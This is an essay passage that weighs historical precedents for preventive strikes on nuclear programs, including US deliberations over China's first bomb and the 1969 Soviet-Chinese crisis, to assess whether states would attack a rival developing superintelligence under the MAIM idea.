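American officials faced a similar choice when China was building its first atomic bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, showed no interest. American officials considered sabotage, commando raids from Taiwan and air attacks. A State Department study in 1964 found that an attack would probably delay the program by only a few years and that a nuclear-armed China would not be dangerous enough to justify one. That September, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb a month later.

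This episode shows that a government can seriously study a preventive attack without ordering one, and that expecting to delay the other side's program only briefly can count against attacking. Intelligence can also be badly wrong. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant they thought was not yet producing any.

The US decision not to attack China's nuclear program before its first test does not show that nuclear weapons deter such attacks, because China had none at the time. China's later restraint also does not show that a government could tolerate a rival's superintelligence. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons when China tested its first, whereas a state without superintelligence might have no comparable means of countering a rival that had it.

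The closer precedent dates from 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal and was fighting the Soviet Union along their border. According to Perkovich (2026), the Soviet Union put its missile forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days that March. He writes that a government might do this to prepare an attack, to help its forces survive one, or to send a warning. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union never attacked them. The risk of Chinese retaliation may have deterred it, but so may American disapproval and the prospect of a long war with a country of 800 million people.

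Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are other precedents. None of these three countries had nuclear weapons. No government has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's homeland to stop it from developing a decisive technology.
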